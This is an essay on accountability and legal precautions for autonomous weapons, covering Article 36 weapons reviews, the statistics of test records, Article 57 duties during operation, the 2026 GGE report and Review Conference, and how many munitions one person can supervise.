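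Gaeta cites a warning by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, so one error can turn into many at the same time. A gunner's mistake does not spread to other gunners in this way. If the resulting strikes happen over weeks rather than minutes, the people in charge have a chance to learn of the flaw, but only if someone investigates and passes on the results.

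Miller (2025) attacks Sparrow's argument more directly in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*. Miller argues that if commanders and politicians deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable and may kill many people, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger share that responsibility. Being unable to predict a particular mistake is no excuse, because the weapon's unpredictability was a reason not to use it.

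This is a strong reply to Sparrow, who looked for someone responsible for the machine's choice and paid less attention to the decision to rely on it. A person who releases a tiger in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but is clearly to blame when it bites someone. The reply is less convincing for a weapon that has passed thorough tests and seemed safer than the alternatives. The people who deploy it may be right to use it even if they know it will occasionally fail, and then it seems wrong to blame them for a failure.

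Miller also holds supervisors morally responsible if they fail to override a weapon when they should. His example is a warship attacked by many aircraft, with no civilians nearby and a delay built into the system so that a person can intervene. The supervisor can realistically shut the whole system down, for instance after learning that the aircraft belong to an ally. But Miller's reason for using the weapon is that there are too many aircraft for a person to handle, so the supervisor could hardly check each target. It is therefore easier to justify holding the supervisor responsible for not stopping the system than for each wrong target.

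Miller denies only a moral gap and allows that there may be a legal one. The legal gap exists, but it is narrower than the one Sparrow describes. It mainly covers negligence, as when a supervisor does not look at an alert or a commander does not ask for the test results. At the ICC, it probably covers recklessness too. The gap may be worse when fault is spread across many people. Bo and colleagues point out that many teams may contribute to one weapon, and a dozen small lapses can together kill as many people as one crime without making anyone guilty.

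Spadaro opposes closing the gap by extending superior responsibility because she thinks this would punish commanders who are not really at fault. She would rather keep a human in sufficient control, so that there is someone to hold directly responsible. Her objection is sound where nobody could have prevented the deaths, but negligence is a kind of fault, and national courts punish people for it. For example, the supervisor of an Uber test car pleaded guilty to endangerment after the car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

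National law can also hold soldiers responsible for negligence. Bo and colleagues note that some states already treat certain negligent violations as war crimes, while others rely on disciplinary measures. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could cover some conduct in war. Soldiers are normally immune from prosecution for acts of war, but only if those acts complied with humanitarian law. An army could therefore often prosecute its own careless supervisor or commander without a new treaty, if it were willing to investigate.

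## What must be done before launch

By the time anyone considers prosecuting a careless supervisor, the people on the bus are dead. Most of the chances to save them came earlier, and many belonged to people who never see the weapon fly, such as the lawyers who approved it and the engineers who tested it. Current law expressly requires some of these preventive steps. Others follow from the broader rules on attacks, and a few appear only in the non-binding report that states adopted in September 2026.

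### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state that buys a munition abroad must conduct its own review. The article does not specify who should conduct the review or how, and states need not publish the results. Only a minority of the parties have made a regular review procedure public. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its new weapons since 1974.

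Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They also check whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers cannot direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects. The answers depend mostly on physical properties for an artillery shell, but for an autonomous weapon they also depend on what its software identifies as a target and where the army uses it. A munition that finds warships on the open sea may be very poor at finding troop carriers in a town. A useful review would therefore approve the weapon for stated targets and surroundings, and the commander would have to receive those conditions along with the weapon.

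Reviewers need not consider every way a weapon could be abused. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 debate, Singapore pointed out that, under the ICRC's commentaries, reviewers assess a weapon by its "normal, intended, or expected use". That limit is sensible, but a munition that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is not being abused. If testing has shown that this happens occasionally, such mistakes are part of the munition's expected use.

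Reviewers can find it hard to decide what to review. On EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a missile battery that takes data from a military weather station but can fire without it. In the shifting networks he describes, reviewers cannot always tell in advance which combination of parts is the weapon. A state could review the combinations it intends to use and forbid its forces to connect any others.

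Software updates cause a similar difficulty. Article 36 covers "new" weapons and does not mention updates, but the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews treats an existing weapon as new if a modification alters its function. Retraining the recognition software can do that even if the hardware stays the same. For example, an update that helps a munition recognise troop carriers under camouflage nets may also make it more likely to attack a bus with luggage on the roof. A correction to the map display would hardly need a new review. The test that best fits the article's purpose is whether the change could affect what the weapon attacks. A weapon that kept learning during operations would meet that test constantly, so no review of it could stay up to date.

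States do not agree on how far the duty reaches. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) objects to a draft that described a list of measures as "in addition to their legal obligations", noting that Article 36 already makes reviews an obligation. Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, took the opposite view on the last day of the talks. According to the United Nations transcript, it accepted a paragraph on legal reviews on the understanding that each state conducts them "in accordance with its own obligations", and it denied that its acceptance showed any rule of customary law. Even a state outside the Protocol must not use unlawful weapons, and it probably could not be sure of complying without some kind of review.

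### What a clean test proves

A review of recognition software is only as good as the test results behind it. Suppose engineers run the munition 300 times and it never picks a wrong target. Let *p* be the true chance of a wrong target in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of a perfect record over *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible, engineers commonly set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

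(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean runs, it gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the error rate. A munition that picks a wrong target once in a hundred runs on average still has about a one in twenty chance of completing all 300 without a mistake. The true rate may be far lower than 1 per cent, but 300 runs are too few to show this.

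Armies also use the same type of munition many times. If each engagement has an independent probability *p* of error, the chance of at least one error in *m* engagements is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 200 engagements carry an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrong target, and an average of two.

| Clean test runs | Highest plausible error rate (95% bound) | Chance of at least one error in 200 engagements at that rate |
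|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

An army that wants good evidence that 200 engagements will all go right therefore needs thousands of test runs without an error. Few armies can afford to fly that many munitions, so engineers rely heavily on simulators and recorded footage. A single error makes the requirement harder to meet, because one error in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent.

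These figures depend on assumptions that rarely hold outside a test range. The runs have to be independent, but 300 runs past the same ten vehicles are probably worth closer to ten trials than 300. The test conditions have to match those of real use, which can include smoke, snow, wreckage and an enemy trying to fool the software. The software has to stay the same, so a major update arguably resets the count to zero. Someone also has to notice every error. Engineers on a range know which vehicle is the bus, but after a strike behind enemy lines the attacking side may never find out what it hit.

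Errors in the field also tend to cluster. If low winter sun makes the software mistake buses for troop carriers, a munition may make no errors for months and then ten in an afternoon. For the same average error rate, clustering lowers the chance of any error below 87 per cent, but makes it much more likely that errors, when they occur, come in large numbers.

A clean record may also be weak evidence about the mistake that matters. If a bus was in view in only 30 of the 300 runs, the record supports an upper bound of about 10 per cent for the chance of mistaking a bus, not 1 per cent. Three hundred perfect runs over empty desert would provide no evidence about buses. Reviewers should therefore ask in how many runs the munition could have made the error they are worried about.

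The M85, an Israeli cluster bomblet, is a well-known example of a weapon whose test results did not hold up in war, even though its fuse was far simpler than recognition software. It had a self-destruct mechanism, and its supporters, relying on tests, put its failure rate at around 1 per cent. King, Dullum and Østern, in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had struck in 2006 and estimated that about 10 per cent of the bomblets had failed to explode.

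### When test results become knowledge

A failure during testing or training is probably the clearest warning of a danger an army can get. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that many training exercises had already revealed the problem. The victims were coalition airmen, so the case did not concern the protection of civilians. But if one of the aircraft had been an airliner, a court applying *Osman* could easily have found that the authorities ought to have known of the risk.

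Responsibility depends partly on who received the results. If the report stayed in a state's procurement office, the state can hardly plead ignorance, because that office is one of its organs. A commander accused as a superior has a stronger defence, at least under *Čelebići*, if the report was held in another ministry and the commander had no access to it.

A test without errors gives more limited knowledge. Planners who have a record of 300 error-free runs and intend to fly 200 missions can quickly work out that the record does not rule out an error rate high enough to make a mistake likely. It would go too far to treat this as knowledge that the munition will make a mistake, because every weapon has been tested a finite number of times, and the same reasoning would put every army on notice about everything it owns. This calculation is better treated as evidence that a reasonable commander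 would have guarded against an error, perhaps by using the munition in smaller numbers and checking the results. It does not establish the near-certainty that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires.

Untested conditions are a stronger ground for constructive knowledge. If the engineers tested the munition only in summer, a commander who uses it in snow has no evidence that it works there, and the test report makes that obvious. For many purposes, it would be enough for a claimant to prove that the army knew it had not tested the munition in snow, even if the army did not know of a fault.

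A state gains little by leaving a weapon untested to avoid embarrassing results, because the law on preventive duties covers what it ought to have known, and Article 36 obliges the parties to find out. An individual officer has more reason to avoid testing, because criminal courts are more forgiving of ignorance. Armies could reduce this temptation by requiring a commander who takes over a weapon to sign for a summary of its test results that includes the conditions in which it has not been tested.

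### Training the people who will supervise

Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to make sure the people under them know their obligations in war. It does not mention machines, but a supervisor who has learned the rules can do little with them without also knowing how the weapon goes wrong. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

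The states in the Group of Governmental Experts had already called for training and instructions for operators in their 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Neither that report nor the Protocol says what the training should contain. Training for the munition that confuses buses with troop carriers should at least include recordings of the mistakes from testing and the error rate, because a supervisor who has only seen the software succeed effectively learns that there are no mistakes to look for.

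### Verifying a target nobody has picked yet

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, the people planning an attack or deciding on it must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Planners can verify a specific target such as a bridge before launch, but when they send a munition to look for troop carriers, nobody knows yet which vehicle it will select.

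The planners therefore have to verify more generally that whatever fits the target profile in that area, during that period, will very probably be military. This requires information about civilian life as well as the enemy, such as where the buses run, whether farmers are moving heavy machinery, and whether people are fleeing along the same roads. The longer the munition searches, the older this information gets. If the planners cannot find out what is there, Article 57 still obliges them to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, which may mean a smaller search area or a different weapon.

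### Limits that can replace some supervision

A tight search area reduces the expected number of wrong strikes because the munition encounters fewer civilian vehicles. That expected number is roughly the number of civilian vehicles encountered, multiplied by the chance that the munition mistakes each one for a target, multiplied by the chance that the supervisor fails to stop the strike.

Suppose that 40 buses will pass through the area during a six-hour search, that the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for troop carriers, and that the supervisor catches three out of four mistakes. The expected number of wrong strikes is 40 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.1 per mission. Suppose instead that the commander has no supervisor available but cuts the area to a fifth and the search to 90 minutes. If traffic is spread evenly, only two buses will pass and the expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.02,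 which makes the smaller mission five times safer for the people on the buses, even without a supervisor.

The numbers are invented, but the point does not depend on them. A supervisor can prevent only the mistakes they notice in time, whereas a limit on area or duration can keep the weapon from encountering the wrong target at all. Limits are therefore most valuable when the supervisor has little time to intervene. Singapore made a similar point about air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The crew of a ship's gun can, however, decide beforehand that the gun will engage only fast objects coming towards the ship, and switch it to manual when friendly aircraft are near.

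A limit on the number of engagements mainly contains clustered errors. If a batch of munitions shares a flaw and the army must stop and check after every five strikes, the flaw can cause at most five wrong strikes before someone has a chance to discover it. Norway told the other delegations that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of engagements was "a very practical way" to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. The limit works only if somebody checks the results during each pause.

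In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These will still be military objects when the munition arrives, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by then. The drawback is that many armed groups travel in ordinary pickup trucks, which are military targets only while the group uses them, and an army fighting such a group would have to attack the trucks some other way.

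The ICRC also wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Reducing the search area does little to lower this risk, because a soldier who surrenders inside it is protected from that moment, however carefully planners studied the area beforehand.

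Limits set before launch can substitute for supervision only against dangers that planners can foresee. Planners cannot foresee that a convoy of evacuees will take a wrong turn, and when that happens, only someone who can still call off the weapon can prevent the harm.

No treaty in force sets a maximum area, duration or number of engagements for autonomous weapons. Some limits are still required by the duty to take precautions and by Article 51 of the Protocol, which prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A commander who releases a munition over a whole province for two days may well break those rules, but nobody can say exactly how much smaller the area would have to be to comply.

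### The American directive

The best-known national rules are in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. In 2026, Tan was still defending its definitions against an overhaul. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

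US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the period and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. After changes to the system, engineers must test it again to make sure that the safety features still work. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

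Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden, large-scale attacks do not need the senior approval. This exemption covers much of what Phalanx and Patriot do. It makes sense for a gun that fires at missiles over the sea, and exempt weapons must still be tested. But it relies partly on supervision in the situations where a supervisor has the least time.

Other countries have their own rules. Britain's directive on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and makes named senior officers responsible for the risks in their organisations. Directives like these are internal orders, so a ministry can rewrite them without consulting anyone abroad, and a victim's family cannot sue on them. They can still be useful evidence. A government that orders its engineers to retest software after changes will find it hard to argue in court that retesting was not feasible.

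### What states adopted on 4 September 2026

The Group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, sets out "a set of elements of an instrument" but leaves open what kind of instrument it would be. A week later, its Chair, In den Bosch, presented it to the committee preparing the next Review Conference, where states review the whole Convention. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specify how people exercise them. They also require that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, and include measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability.

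Each of these formulas resulted from a dispute. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgment and control". Israel objected that this word order suggested continuous human control over the weapon's operation, when people can also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Pakistan replied that if only the judgment is called human, a reader might conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway considered the older wording already a major concession and was very sceptical of changing it, but would consider the change if the rest of the text preserved the substance.

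The more important question was whether people can exercise all their control before launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the Chair asked delegations this at an earlier session. In the final week, he proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use will comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan objected to this wording because a commander could satisfy it by determining in good faith that everything would be lawful, regardless of how much control anyone had over the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the duty of constant care sometimes requires people to reassess the attack as circumstances change.

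Ireland suggested that people must keep the ability to act on their judgment for as long as the system is operating. Singapore thought this implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence. Norway read it more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon then.

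Pakistan's best point was that taking care is different from having the capacity to stop a weapon. A supervisor may watch the screen with perfect attention while the link is down. The army has then met a standard of care. Under a standard of capacity, it would have to explain why it launched a weapon that it could not stop, or show that the limits set beforehand made stopping it unnecessary. The capacity standard is much closer to what the victims need, and it need not rule out air defences, provided that tight limits count as a way of carrying out a judgment.

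The Chair rewrote the passage on 3 September as a compromise. The next day, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the text should be read "as requiring constant direct human control" and that the text creates no standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

The text also lists practical measures of control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the measures in the version before delegations that week included oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Türkiye understood the adopted paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, for instance in navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised.

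Delegations never settled whether the measures are compulsory. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel described them as tools that may help in particular circumstances. Bangladesh feared that words such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. The ICRC insisted that all the measures are necessary, even if the details vary, and pointed out that some are already mild, requiring only that a user *can* do certain things. Norway praised the Chair's introductory sentence as "quite clever" because it made the list neither mandatory nor optional, but a commander cannot tell from that sentence whether the measures are required.

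Such a list may demand little. An army could satisfy the deactivation measure, for example, with a button that works on the test range, even if nobody is monitoring the weapon or jamming is likely. The measure is useful only if the army also tests the button under jamming and decides in advance what the weapon will do if the signal does not get through.

The revised draft of 3 September still included the safeguards on bias, which Armenia welcomed. "Bias" can mean a skew in the software's training data or automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than they should. An army reduces data bias by testing the weapon on the kinds of people and vehicles it will encounter. It reduces automation bias chiefly by training operators and giving them better screens.

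### What disappeared on the way

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, a provision already missing from the July 2026 draft. It also mentioned a limit on the number of engagements. The Chair's proposals in the final week left this out, on the view that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader phrase covered the point but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible, a position that the arithmetic of clustered errors supports.

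On 3 September, the Chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and related matters and left the subject to future negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia would have liked the text to cover the transfer of such weapons and the risk that they reach people who should not have them.

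The December clause on taking "all appropriate steps" against violations would have been the text's closest thing to a general preventive duty. The wording here was also becoming lighter. The Chair said that he had adapted two late paragraphs, apparently those on responsibility, to differing national obligations and had cut one of them down to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". For a state that hosts a relay station or a weapons factory, the duty to prevent harm therefore still comes from older law, such as *Corfu Channel*.

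The Chair also softened a requirement about understanding the weapon. The July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC thought essential to applying the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The Chair reasoned that nobody can ensure that a person understands something, so the revised text requires only that the weapon *can* be understood. The change is logical, but it shifts the burden. A weapon whose manual explains its error rate meets the revised requirement even if its supervisor has never opened the manual.

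### How states read the same report

The report is not binding, so its effect depends largely on what governments think they agreed to. For Russia, it changes almost nothing. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that existing law fully applies, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves which specific forms of human control to use. He added that these weapons could reduce harm in war. That may be true of some of them, but a state would need test results to show it.

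The United States visibly influenced the wording. It had proposed referring to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict, instead of to "applicable international law, in particular IHL". The Chair adopted similar wording, which also matches the Convention's preamble. Norway thought the two versions meant much the same, since human rights law also applies in armed conflict. By other delegations' accounts, the United States accepted that people should give effect to their judgments, but counted measures taken before the weapon's use as one way to do so. It saw the listed measures as tools, not requirements. It also wanted commanders judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. That last point is close to existing law and hard to fault, provided that the information includes what a competent commander would have asked for.

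Türkiye read even the firmest passages narrowly. It listed six paragraphs that use "must", including those on prohibitions and legal reviews, and understood each as repeating obligations that a state already has. One of these, paragraph 32, prohibited in the July draft the use of weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. If Türkiye is right, the report gives a claimant no new rule to rely on, though it makes an existing one easier to apply to a munition with an oversized search area.

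Austria, the most openly disappointed, said the outcome remained "quite below our expectations" and blamed a few delegations for last-minute changes to a text that had taken three years. It still considered the remaining elements a solid basis for a treaty. Before the final session, the ICRC had similarly wanted states to preserve the stronger July draft as a baseline and then strengthen it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to begin negotiations.

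Austria had replied at an earlier session to the argument that existing law is enough, saying that nothing forbids states to develop humanitarian law and that doing so is their job. It mentioned the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The comparison is apt because the evidence on the M85 helped persuade governments that they could not safely base regulation on a promised failure rate. But the states that wanted to keep cluster munitions, including the United States and Russia, did not join the convention.

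### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide on next steps. By its midpoint, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That was about three-quarters of the 128 taking part, but the conference made decisions by consensus. It did not agree to negotiate a treaty, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to American and Russian opposition.

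The talks ended early on Saturday, 21 November. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the conference's chair, Julien Thöni, said the participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) described the same decision more soberly. It reported that experts will continue working on a text until 2028 and are to recommend whether it should be legally binding, but that there is no agreement to negotiate a new protocol.

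The word "instrument" fits both descriptions because it can mean a treaty or a political declaration. A commander preparing a launch in 2027 will therefore have the same legal duties as before, under customary law and, if the commander's state has joined it, the Protocol. If the experts continue to decide by consensus, any state can block the recommendation to make the instrument binding.

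## What must be done while the weapon is operating

An attacker still has duties under two paragraphs of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I after launching a weapon, while the weapon searches for a target. Neither paragraph mentions supervisors, screens or communications links, so lawyers disagree about how much monitoring they require.

### Constant care and the duty to call off an attack

Article 57(1) requires that in military operations "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population", as well as individual civilians and their property. In *Machine Autonomy and the Constant Care Obligation*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, the legal scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja argue that this duty is separate from the rest of the article and wider. It covers every movement or activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, while the rest of the article covers attacks.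 It therefore applies to a driverless supply truck and to a munition that is still flying to its search area. Jenks and Liivoja agree with an International Law Association study group that constant care is a continuous obligation of conduct, which a state meets by exercising due diligence. Some readers, however, treat the paragraph as an introduction with no force of its own, because it opens an article headed "Precautions in attack".

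Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The duty to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but this paragraph does not specify who must act, so it can bind a supervisor who had no part in the planning.

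The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats both duties as customary law, which would bind even states outside the Protocol. The customary version of the second duty requires the attacker to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The treaty text has no such qualification, but the difference is probably small, since courts are unlikely to blame a gunner for failing to recall a shell already fired. The harder question is whether an attacker who could keep the ability to stop an attack may choose not to.

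### Whether a duty to stop is also a duty to watch

If nobody monitors the weapon, an error may never become apparent. Read literally, Article 57(2)(b) would then let an army stop monitoring and so escape the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Few lawyers would accept that, but they disagree about what the army must do instead. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, find no general answer in the law and trace the dispute to two views of what humanitarian law requires. One is that it regulates effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines that keeps the effects lawful. The other is that people must also make certain judgments themselves.

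The argument for monitoring a weapon while it operates starts with the word "constant" in the duty of constant care. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, takes it to require "situational awareness at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". The ICRC adds that information about an attack must be kept up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It argues that instructions issued beforehand cannot be enough alone, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after they are given. It concludes that designers must allow the user to monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time.

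The ICRC also relies on the duty to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. If two munitions would do the same job and only one of them can be stopped, the attacker may have to use that one, or a weapon with no autonomy. This is a good argument because it does not require a new duty to watch the weapon, but it helps only when the attacker has a suitable alternative. The ICRC also wants a new treaty to require supervision and timely deactivation, which suggests that it does not think existing law is clear enough.

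Some scholars would go further. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter draws on Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of the demands made in the debate. Some contributors want humans to be able to cancel or modify attacks, others want them to have "sufficient time" to intervene, and the strictest want direct human control "at all times". Winter prefers the stricter requirements, partly because software can reproduce racial and gender bias. But bias is a better reason to test the software and restrict its targets than to require stricter human control, because a supervisor with a few seconds and a blurred picture is unlikely to correct it.

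Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, denies that the law requires human judgment in selecting targets. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Jensen also points out that soldiers cannot recall a missile or a shell after firing it, and that nobody thinks such weapons are unlawful for that reason. Several states, including Türkiye, also reject any duty of continuous control.

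Yet Jensen also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon's own sensors. He therefore agrees with the ICRC that it must be possible to stop such an attack, but disagrees about whether a person must be the one to stop it.

The comparison with missiles is also weaker than it looks. A shell usually lands within a minute or two of someone choosing its target. The Harpy NG, an Israeli anti-radar munition, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to an article that Jensen quotes, and it selects the radar itself. What planners knew at launch may be badly out of date by the time it does so.

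Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides target verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. Nobody can complete the last step at launch, because the weapon has not yet selected an object. He therefore thinks the ICRC is wrong to expect users to make the whole legal assessment when they activate the weapon. But he finds nothing in Article 57 that requires a person to perform every step. The Harpy, for example, automatically breaks off its attack if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting.

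That works because the Harpy's sensor measures the thing that has changed. But if a munition has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, running the same software again will probably give the same wrong answer. Catching that mistake requires an independent check, such as a different kind of sensor or a person with a clear picture of the target.

Assessing the risk to bystanders is harder to automate. Sari sees three options. The weapon could send its sensor data to people who judge whether the harm would be excessive, which slows the attack. The army could leave that judgment to the machine, though he thinks present technology does not allow this. Or it could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which makes the weapon much less useful.

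The best reading is probably that an attacker must keep collecting whatever information it feasibly can, and must not give up a feasible means of stopping the attack. This does not require a person to watch every weapon constantly. A munition that searches for warships on an otherwise empty sea may need little more than its own sensors and a timer. It is much harder to see how an army could meet this duty if its weapon searched a town for six hours and nobody could intervene.

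The duty of constant care may sometimes favour less human control. Jenks and Liivoja suggest that if autonomous vehicles became less likely than remotely piloted ones to hit civilians, states that had them might be obliged to use them.

### Five steps in fifteen seconds

To stop a wrong strike, people and equipment have to detect a sign of the error, understand it, decide what to do, send the command and confirm that the weapon has carried it out. A failure at any step can make the others useless.

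When an American gunship attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, headquarters was slow to understand a warning that had arrived early enough to save lives. The gunship was crewed, and its equipment for sending video and electronic messages had failed in flight. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said that the attack began at 2:08 a.m. and that the organisation reached an American officer at 2:20. Headquarters did not realise the mistake until 2:37, by which time the gunship had stopped firing.

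In other cases, the operator has almost no time to intervene. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. The first bomb, which a crew member was guiding by video, hit a passenger train that had come onto the bridge. A committee set up by the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the crew member had less than seven or eight seconds to react, and it found insufficient grounds to investigate the first bomb.

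Suppose a munition's intervention window is 15 seconds, starting when its camera first shows that the "troop carrier" is a bus. Signals take one second in each direction.

| Step | Time needed | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the supervisor | 1 s | 1 s |
| The supervisor notices the alert | 4 s | 5 s |
| The supervisor judges that the target is a bus | 6 s | 11 s |
| The supervisor orders a stop | 1 s | 12 s |
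| The order reaches the munition | 1 s | 13 s |

The munition breaks off the attack with two seconds to spare, and its confirmation reaches the supervisor at 14 seconds. If no confirmation arrives by then, the supervisor needs another second to repeat the order, which reaches the munition at 16 seconds, too late. For a repeated order to arrive in time, the equipment would have to send it automatically.

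Suppose that two munitions raise an alert at the same moment. The supervisor stops one as before and turns to the other at 12 seconds. Noticing, judging and ordering take another 11 seconds, and the order arrives at 24 seconds, nine seconds after the window closed. Even a supervisor who noticed both alerts at once would not get the second order through until 20 seconds. To save both buses, that supervisor would have to judge each picture in three and a half seconds.

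The supervisor in this example has done nothing wrong. If there is a breach, it was the earlier decision to have one person supervise two munitions that could both need attention within the same 15 seconds.

A better stop command would make every munition circle at the press of one button. Article 57(2)(b) allows an attacker to suspend an attack as well as cancel it, and suspending requires less certainty, so the supervisor could press the button on noticing the alerts and assess them afterwards. The order would arrive at seven seconds (1 + 4 + 1 + 1), in time for both munitions. For a weapon that can already circle, the button would probably cost little to add, so an army would struggle to explain why it was not feasible. It would not suit a gun defending a ship, because an incoming missile could hit the ship while the crew studied a picture.

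### How many weapons one person can supervise

Engineers have a simple formula for the number of robots one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues, computer scientists in the United States, developed it in the early 2000s. They divide the time a robot can work acceptably without attention (neglect time, NT) by the time the person must spend on it at each turn (interaction time, IT), and add one for the robot being attended to:

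fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If each munition needs attention once every ten minutes, and noticing, judging and ordering take 11 seconds in total, the neglect time is 589 seconds. The formula then gives 589/11 + 1, or about 54 munitions.

Using that number for a veto would be a serious mistake. The formula measures whether the supervisor has enough time in total, and it treats a robot waiting for the supervisor as merely idle. That is reasonable for a robot that stops when it needs help, but a munition that attacks unless someone vetoes it does not stop while it waits.

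In the example, each alert occupies the supervisor for 11 seconds, leaving two seconds to spare in the response window. The supervisor will therefore usually answer too late when an alert comes less than nine seconds after another. If alerts arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per second, the chance that a given alert came less than nine seconds after another is 1 − e^(−9r).

| Munitions per supervisor | Average time between alerts | Chance that an alert comes too soon after another |
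|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 s | 4% |
| 20 | 30 s | 26% |
| 54 | 11 s | 56% |

A commander who wanted to keep that chance below 5 per cent could give each supervisor at most three munitions. With real alerts the chance would often be higher, because errors in the field tend to cluster.

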